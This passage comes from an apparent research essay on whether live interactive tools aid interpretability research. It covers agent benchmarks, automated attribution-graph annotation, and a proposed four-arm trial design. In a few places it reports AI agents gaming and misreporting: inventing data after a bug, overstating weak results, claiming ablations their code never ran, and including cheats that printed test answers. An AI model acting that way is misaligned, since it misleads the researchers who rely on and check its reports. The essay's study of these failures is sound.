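| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but much worse at finding features that steer the model. One likely reason is that the agents could measure activations but couldn't steer the model during the search, as a slider allows, so they had to choose features without testing their effects. The experts also had an advantage, because the researchers used the evaluation texts when they selected and checked the expert features.

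The benchmark has no single-pass condition, so it can't show how much the repeated rounds helped. Comparing the agents' search habits is a rough substitute. After testing some candidates, Gemini 3.8 Flash went back to look for new ones in 88 percent of its investigations, while Kimi K3 did so in 17 percent and got the best overall score. Across all ten agents, those that went back more often didn't tend to score higher overall (the rank correlation is about −0.05). This is weak evidence because the agents differ in many other ways.

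An extra round of testing sometimes clearly helped. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so the agent concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert feature instead. In another investigation, the same agent designed a good test but misread the result. It submitted a feature for Portuguese even though the feature had responded more strongly to the English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81).

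More testing didn't guarantee a better choice. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 submitted the expert feature almost equally often, in 25 and 24 of 60 investigations. In another 27 investigations, Opus 5 tested the expert feature directly but submitted something else, and Sonnet 5 did this in nine. Sonnet 5 more often retrieved the feature in a search but never tested it.

### Fixed tools, notebooks and text for agents

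Fixed tools limit an agent to the experiments their designers planned for, just as a slider page limits its user. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a full notebook but decided, without testing one, that it would cost more and be harder to debug. Even with fixed tools, the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or about $6,000 to $27,000 for the roughly 16,000 features in the SAE they studied. Goodfire claims that notebooks are better than scripts, so the two accounts don't contradict each other.

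In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents explain 84 small circuits whose workings the researchers already knew. The agents could use ready-made tools, write their own code or combine the two. The agents assigned each component one of five roles, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79 percent right, compared with 44 percent (72/163) for always choosing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the whole circuit's task correctly in 83 percent of cases.

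The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. Some test plans were incomplete, and much of the code didn't run. Only 52 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Reliable ready-made tests might therefore help even agents that can write their own.

How a tool presents its results also matters. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design statistical models for tables of data, meant to predict accurately and print summaries that a language model could reason about. Four data-analysis agents using the best designs on 13 datasets scored 8 to 73 percent higher than with standard tools. Pointing the agents to two existing packages made little difference, so the improvement didn't come just from recommending a package.

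The weakest agent gained the most and the strongest gained the least, so better agents may need less of this kind of help. A language model did the scoring, and the study didn't cover language models' internals. Some designs also included cheats that printed answers to the tests used during development. Still, a steering page could easily include a short table of results at each steering strength for agents, alongside its charts for people.

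### Grouping the features in attribution graphs

People used to read attribution graphs themselves in an interactive display, looking up the texts that activate each feature and grouping features with similar roles. This can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature, then sort the descriptions into named groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents.

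The program was tested on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model answers by first working out that the state is Texas. It found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two of the remaining graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, which is good evidence that they mattered. But GPT-5 mini was given the questions, so it could guess the intermediate step. On arithmetic, where the steps are less obvious, its labels were too coarse to capture how the model works.

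The same researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs of the model completing text from Wikipedia, which would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". When the model continued, it named a river, so it may have been planning ahead, as in the rhyming poem. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so we don't know what the rating model missed.

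*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the same job, but used a program rather than a language model to group the neurons. The program measures which earlier words influenced each neuron and which outputs the neuron promoted, then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models then propose and score descriptions of each group.

An expert also described eight groups from the same information. Each description's score measures how well another language model could use it to predict the measurements, with 1 as a perfect score. The expert and the program were about equal at describing what influenced a group (0.78 and 0.77), but the program was better at describing what the group promoted (0.81 compared with 0.65). However, the program wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the best, so it had more chances than the expert.

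ADAG also recovered the known steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers switched off the group for names of capital cities, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". A person still chooses the number of groups, but these results suggest that people no longer need to do most of the sorting by hand, at least on questions whose steps are fairly obvious.

### Checking as the bottleneck

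Agents can produce experiments much faster than people can review them, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. Goodfire also found that its agents were biased toward optimism. Some invented data when a bug stopped them from getting real results. Others described near-worthless scores as "meaningful signal", highlighted the one input in a hundred that worked, or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. The company uses other agents as critics to catch these errors.

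In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) also argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He described agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model to test their effect when their code had not done so.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. One human reviewer per project tried to reproduce the results and test whether they held in new settings, which took an average of 2.2 hours. At that rate, one person can review about 18 projects in 40 hours, however many agents are running. If half of those projects hold up, the reviewer will have confirmed nine results, and giving the agents a faster steering tool wouldn't raise that number.

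An AI reviewer with the same checklist found 67 of the 87 failures that people had found, and 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent on average when it could read the report but not the code, or read the code but not run it. The human reviewers, three of the paper's authors, rated the AI reviewer's findings highly, but independent reviewers might rate them lower. Over 90 percent of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, including some of those by people.

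### Work that people may still do best

These studies hardly test whether people are better than agents at choosing questions, the most obvious job to leave to people. *SAEScientist-Bench* supplies the concept, and Khan and Haklay gave their agents a circuit to explain. In one early trial, Goodfire asked an agent only to find interesting features in a model trained on DNA, and it found one that Goodfire's researchers had already published. Goodfire also says that agents propose surprisingly good follow-up experiments. These are selected examples, but they give little reason to assume that only people can choose what to study.

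A little more evidence suggests that people with live tools notice things that automated methods miss. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are better explained by what they make the model write than by what activates them. The automated methods consistently described these features wrongly. A human expert worked out that one of them anticipated a word related to applications, while Delphi described the texts that activated it. The agent could steer the model to discover such effects, but it rarely did, because the scoring didn't reward explanations based on them. Scoring that did might remove much of the experts' advantage.

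Agents may notice things that people miss. Goodfire gives the example of a DNA model that behaves differently when it reads TAA, TAG or TGA. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in those letters, but an agent would probably recognize them as the three sequences that tell a cell to stop building a protein.

The evidence for human involvement is strongest for checking. In Bai and colleagues' study, people found 20 failures that the AI reviewer missed, so replacing those people would have let some errors through. Reviewers don't necessarily need a page with sliders, because many of the problems were found only by running the code, which they can do in a notebook. A live page could help a reviewer check a claim about what a feature does, since she could try a few prompts of her own before spending two hours on a full review. If the claim fails on those prompts, she saves most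 of that time. She still needs the larger test if it passes.

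## How to measure what interactivity contributes

Measuring what interactivity contributes requires timing researchers, checking whether their findings are true, and separating the effect of live control from the effects of a good tool's other features. Each commonly used measure covers only part of this.

### Time, ratings and insight counts

Time on task is easy to record but hard to interpret when people can stop whenever they like. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, had 30 people explore data on gene activity, each with one of five charting tools, until they felt they would learn nothing more. People who used a tool called HCE on data from lupus patients finished early because they found the analysis too difficult and gave up, so their short times were not a sign of efficiency.

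Researchers who measure only time can miss the main effect of interactivity, even when everyone finishes the same task. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for the faulty step in a language model's reasoning. They found it in 85.2 percent of cases with the best interactive format and 66.1 percent with ordinary written reasoning, but the differences in time were not significant.

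Usability ratings are even less informative about speed. *AdaLens* (2026) presents an interface for following and redirecting AI agents as they analyze data. Its users gave it 87 out of 100, and all 12 felt that it would support long analyses better than a chat window. They didn't use a chatbot in the study, so they were comparing it with ones they remembered.

Saraiya and colleagues developed insight counts because they thought the set tasks in most experiments were too simple to represent real exploration. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers later noted from the videotapes when each insight came, whether it was correct, and whether it answered a question the participant had listed at the start. A biologist scored each insight's value from 1 to 5. A remark that one gene was high in one experiment earned 1 or 2 points, while an insight that created or tested a hypothesis earned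 4 or 5.

Only two of the 30 participants in Saraiya and colleagues' study reported anything incorrect, whereas over 60 percent of the insights in Zgraggen's experiment were false. Different definitions of error probably explain much of this gap. Saraiya and colleagues counted misreadings of a chart, so a chance pattern that somebody read correctly would not count as an error.

Saraiya and colleagues also asked participants every 10 to 15 minutes to estimate how much of the total possible insight they had gained. With the two tools that offered the most kinds of chart, these estimates kept rising after people had stopped reporting anything new. The researchers suggest that seeing the same data in several ways made people more confident that they hadn't missed much.

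Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Toward measuring visualization insight* (North, 2006) examines how well a controlled experiment can measure insight. *Defining Insight for Visual Analytics* (Chang, Ziemkiewicz et al., 2009) discusses North's view of insight as complex, deep and unexpected. Most remarks in a think-aloud session don't fit that description. *To score or not to score?* (Smuc, Mayr et al., 2009) points out that insight studies use varying definitions and measure different things, so twelve insights in one study may not be comparable to twelve in another. An interpretability study could avoid much of this problem by counting only claims that a script can test.

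### A small study with checkable answers

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) timed people on questions with known answers. AgentGUI is an interface for following long-running AI agents. Eight participants each read the records of two agent runs, one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. Four people started with AgentGUI and four with the dashboard. This counterbalancing stops people's improvement during a session from favoring one tool.

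Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38 percent less time. They also got 93 percent of answers right with AgentGUI, compared with 80 percent with the dashboard, so they hadn't gained speed by being careless.

The test compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in reading speed between people. If the interface made no difference, each participant's two interface labels would be equally likely to be the other way round. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels, and six of these produce an average difference at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023.

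With so few participants, a single score or exclusion can change the averages. One participant scored 50 percent with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would rise from 80 to about 84. Zhao and colleagues dropped a question that had taken 833 seconds because the participant was interrupted. Keeping it would have moved one of the two average times by about 6 seconds. They removed another question after finding that it had no correct answer, and accepted more answers to two others. These choices are reasonable, but researchers running a larger trial should set exclusion rules and have an outsider try the questions before the trial begins.

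The study compared two interactive displays, and participants looked up facts with guidance on where to find them. Its method would suit a trial of interactivity, but its 38 percent saving doesn't predict the result of such a trial.

### A trial with four arms

A trial with four conditions could separate the effects of different parts of interactivity. In every condition, researchers would study the same model and features through the same displays. Each task would have a checkable answer, such as which feature causes a particular mistake. Some tasks could use planted flaws, and others natural behavior whose causes the organizers have already tested.

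| Arm | What the researcher does | When she sees a result | What the comparison with live control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live control | chooses and runs each intervention | after about 2 seconds | |
| Precomputed grid | reads finished results in any order | immediately | running interventions one at a time |
| Replay | watches another researcher's live session | when the other researcher did | choosing the steps herself |
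| Live control with added delay | chooses and runs each intervention | after about 30 seconds | short waits |

Suppose a task offers 40 features, 8 steering strengths and 50 prompts. The grid contains 40 × 8 × 50 = 16,000 outputs, which a script could generate in about nine hours at two seconds each. Researchers in the live arm could run any of the same 16,000 interventions, but would see only the results they asked for. Both groups could therefore reach the same evidence. If the two groups did equally well, an overnight run with a good display would be enough.

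This comparison leaves out one strength of live tools, the ability to write new prompts. A second set of tasks could allow new prompts in the live arm to measure how much they add. The organizers should also report how long they took to prepare the grid, since a researcher would normally have to write the script for it herself.

The delayed arm tests the effect of latency. Some of its extra time would be spent waiting, so subtracting the waits, as Morfield and colleagues did in 1969, would show whether the delay also slowed people's thinking.

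In the replay arm, each researcher would watch a recording of someone else's complete session on a task she hadn't done, with that person's conclusion removed. The organizers would have to replay failed sessions as well as successful ones, because showing only the best would give viewers a better guide than the live group had. A viewer can't get ahead of the recording, so the time she takes to find the answer isn't comparable with the live group's. The fairer measures are whether she has the right answer at the end and how well she understands the model.

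None of these comparisons tests dragging, because the live arms share the same slider. A fifth arm with typed commands could do that.

### Earlier experiments with replays

Psychologists call the replay method yoking, and their results with it are mixed. In one experiment from *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018), 20 people dragged pucks around a simulated table to work out which of two pucks was heavier and whether the two attracted or repelled each other. Another 20 people each watched a replay of one person's session, and 24 watched pucks that nobody was controlling.

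People who controlled the pucks answered about 66 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for those who watched replays, although both groups saw the same events. The replay group did no better than people who watched uncontrolled pucks. Those in control were also more confident, averaging 79 out of 100 compared with 65 for the replay group, so in this case the more confident group was also more accurate.

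*Spatial Reasoning With External Visualizations* (2008), by contrast, reports that people who could control a display of a three-dimensional object drew its cross-sections better than people who couldn't, but that this advantage disappeared when both groups saw the same views. In a further experiment, people who watched well-chosen movements did better than those who controlled the display ineffectively.

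Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, found that the effect of choosing one's own examples depended on the structure of the problem. Bramley and colleagues explain that when a rule depended on two properties, many learners expected it to depend on one, varied only that one, and did worse than people who saw random examples. A researcher with the wrong idea about a feature could similarly do worse with a slider than with a grid, because the grid would show her results she hadn't thought to ask for.

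### Order and practice

Each researcher would do a different task in each arm, and the organizers would vary the order so that every arm came first, second, third and last equally often. They would also rotate the tasks, so that no arm always got the easiest one.

The order of tasks can greatly affect how long they take. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), people judged reports of possible security flaws in software. Their median time fell from 5.1 minutes for the first report in a block to 1.2 minutes for the fourth, whether through practice or haste. If everyone goes through the arms of a study in the same order, as in the study by Labarta and colleagues, a similar drop could look like an effect of the tool.

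The tasks must also be harder than Labarta's, in which everyone corrected the model's predictions. A pilot should find tasks that most people finish within two hours but some fail.

### Four outcomes

The main outcome would be the time from when a researcher opens the task to when she submits a correct claim. To discourage guessing, each wrong claim could add ten minutes to her time, roughly the time it takes to check one. Researchers who have not submitted a correct claim after two hours must stay in the analysis, because dropping them would favor a tool that helped a few people quickly and left everyone else stuck. Survival analysis, a set of methods for data on waiting times, can treat their result as "more than two hours".

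The second outcome is the share of findings that hold on new prompts. Each researcher would write her claims in a form that a script can test, such as "strengthening this feature makes the model mention ships". The script would try the intervention, and random directions for comparison, on 500 prompts she hadn't seen. The organizers would decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to count.

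The third outcome is how accurately she predicts interventions she hasn't seen. With the tool switched off, she would give the probability of a stated result for each of 20 new interventions. The usual score is

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect predictions score 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. This measures understanding that a single claim about one feature might not reveal.

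Finally, before learning which of her answers were right, the researcher would estimate how much faster or slower she had worked with live control than with the grid. If she estimates a time saving of 30 percent and the measured saving is 10 percent, she has overestimated it by 20 percentage points. Averaging this gap over all participants would show whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the saving, and by how much.

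Payment should increase for true findings and decrease for false ones, as in the experiment by Sarma and colleagues.

### Results that would favor each answer

The organizers should publish their interpretation of each possible result before they collect data. They might decide that a saving under 10 percent is too small to justify building an interface.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Live control saves more than 10 percent over the grid, and its findings hold up as often | interactive tools speed discovery |
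| The data rule out a saving of more than 10 percent, but researchers believe they saved more | the tools mainly feel productive |
| Live control is faster, but fewer findings hold up | compare true findings per hour, including time for checking |
| Live control beats the delayed version but not the grid | short waits matter, and stored results can provide them |
| Live control leads to better predictions than replay | choosing the steps matters, and a notebook may be enough |

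The second conclusion, that the tool has no useful effect, requires more than a failure to find a significant difference. If the trial found no difference in speed with 35 researchers, the true effect could still be anywhere from 18 percent faster to 22 percent slower, given the variation assumed below. Narrowing the margin of error to about 10 percent would take roughly 125 researchers, so showing that a tool has no useful effect is harder than showing that it has a fairly large one.

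### How many researchers the trial needs

Because each researcher works in every arm, the calculation uses the difference between her own times. Taking logarithms first makes a 25 percent saving count equally on a short task and a long one. The number of researchers needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here *d* is the average difference in log time that the trial should be able to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across researchers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

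A 25 percent time saving gives *d* = −ln(0.75) = 0.288. Changes to an interface can save this much time, at least on short tasks. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), people took an average of 182 seconds with an assistant that changed the page in front of them, 25 percent less than the average of 242 seconds with a chat assistant.

The value of *s* is harder to choose. The 28-to-1 ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers in Grant and Sackman's trial mixes people who worked online with people who worked offline, and Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, calls it incorrect. Prechelt examines a much larger set of programming experiments and finds that when four or five people do the same task under the same conditions, the slowest typically takes about four times as long as the fastest.

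A fourfold range among five people corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log time (ln 4 / 2.33 ≈ 0.6, since the range of five random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations). If a person's log times on two tasks have a correlation of *r*, then

s = 0.6 × √(2 × (1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.5, *s* is also 0.6. The sample size is then

n = 2.8² × 0.6² / 0.288² ≈ 34.03

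which rounds up to 35 researchers. The number grows with the square of *s*, so doubling the variation quadruples it.

| s | Researchers needed to detect a 25% saving | Researchers needed to detect a 15% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 190 |
| 1.0 | 95 | 297 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed when groups are small, and adding two people to each figure roughly corrects this. It also covers only one comparison. If the trial compares live control with each of the other three arms and divides the 5 percent error risk among those comparisons, the number of people needed rises from 35 to 46, or to 48 if the organizers want equal numbers in each of four orders.

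Giving each researcher two tasks per arm instead of one could reduce the number of researchers needed. If all the variation came from the tasks, 18 researchers would be enough for the single comparison. But the tool probably helps some people more than others, and extra tasks don't reduce that variation.

### Learning, choice of question and rare discoveries

A two-hour task mostly shows how people use a tool that is new to them. Two of the six people who tried GeneSpring, the most complicated tool in the study by Saraiya and colleagues, spent 45 minutes trying to learn it and then gave up. Saraiya and colleagues also note that biologists spend days, weeks or even months analyzing their data, and that the study's participants took less care than they would have with data from their own experiments. The organizers of an interpretability trial could test people in their first week with a tool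 and again after three months, with new tasks each time.

The trial also assigns researchers their questions, so it can't show how a live tool affects which questions they choose. The tool might help them notice better questions, or it might lead them to favor features that respond nicely to a slider. To measure this, the organizers could let researchers choose their own questions for a month, then have experts score the findings for importance without knowing which tool each researcher used. The scoring could be modeled on the 1-to-5 scale for insights.

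Rare discoveries are much harder to measure. Suppose grids lead to one major discovery in 1,000 hours and live tools lead to two. In a trial where 36 researchers each spend two hours with the live tool, the chance of seeing even one major discovery with it is about 13 percent. If researchers spent 10,000 hours with each tool, they would expect about 10 discoveries with grids and 20 with live tools. Even if the tools were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten.

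### Records from everyday research

Field studies can last long enough to catch some of what a trial misses. In *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics*, Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006) followed the analysis of a biological dataset from raw data to the insights the analyst was looking for. They argued that short studies miss how people use tools over the long term.

Interface logs are the easiest record to collect. A feature page can store every prompt, feature and strength a researcher tries, which gives a rough count of comparisons for later statistical correction. Logs measure thinking time less reliably. In the study of security reports, the software recorded how long each report stayed selected but not when people made up their minds, so the researchers had to work out decision times from session transcripts.

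A staggered rollout adds a comparison group. A laboratory with 12 teams could give the tool to three randomly chosen teams each month. In the second month, six teams would have it and six wouldn't, so a new model or an approaching deadline would affect both groups. Every team would get the tool within four months, which makes the delay easier to accept. But twelve teams are too few to detect small effects, and people who have the tool may run tests for colleagues who don't.

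The most useful record would list each hypothesis when a researcher first thinks of it, with its source, her confidence in it and the hours she spends on it. Someone would update the entry when a test supports or refutes the hypothesis, or when she abandons it. Suppose that after six months the record lists 300 hypotheses from a feature page and 50 from scripts. Researchers spent 200 hours on those from the feature page, and tests supported 40. They spent 90 hours on those from scripts, and tests supported 15. The feature page produced one supported hypothesis every five hours and scripts produced one every six, even though a smaller share of the page's hypotheses passed testing (13 percent compared with 30).

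Published success stories, such as the baseball patch, leave out these totals. But the list alone can't show which tool is better, because researchers choose the tool that suits the question. Combining the list with a staggered rollout would help, as would automatically logging ideas that researchers test and quickly forget.

### Costs, scarce experts and refusals

A trial in which 48 researchers each do four two-hour tasks takes 384 hours of their time, not counting training or preparing the tasks. At $150 an hour, that costs $57,600. Paying less may change who takes part, as METR believes happened when it cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour for its second trial of AI coding tools.

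Finding 48 people with enough experience may be harder than paying them. The study of gene data also needed an expert to judge the insights, and that person couldn't take part in the experiment. Interpretability has few experts, which is another reason to check the findings with scripts. Several laboratories could each recruit ten people and use the same tasks, as long as each participant works in every arm.

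Some researchers may refuse to work without their usual tool, as many programmers did in METR's second trial. Those who expect to gain most from live control are probably the most likely to refuse, and if they are right about the benefit, the trial would underestimate it. Researchers should find a grid with a good display easier to accept than no tool. The organizers should still ask participants to commit to a list of tasks before learning which arm each task is in, and should report how many drop out of each arm.

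### AI agents as participants

AI agents would remove the shortage of participants. An agent can attempt the same task in all four arms without remembering its earlier attempts, so differences between tasks would not affect the comparison between arms. For the replay arm, the organizers could give one agent the record of another's session. They could also use hundreds of runs to find tasks that are too easy or have more than one defensible answer, before any researcher spends two hours on them.

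Agents can't replace people in every part of the trial. A 30-second delay doesn't make an agent lose its train of thought, and an agent that reads results as text gains nothing from a clearer chart. An agent's estimate of its own speed is weak evidence of whether a tool feels productive to a person. Agents are better suited to testing whether choosing each step leads to more true findings than reading a grid or a replay. That result is useful to a laboratory where agents do most of the experiments, even if it doesn't apply to people.

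Even then, a thousand runs of one model can't stand in for a thousand researchers, because the runs share the same habits, such as giving up on a useful tool after a few attempts. A different model may not have those habits, so the organizers would need to test several models and report each one separately. They could also include both people and agents, as *Beyond Chat and Clicks* did by adding an autonomous agent as a third condition. This would show whether the same arm performs best for both.
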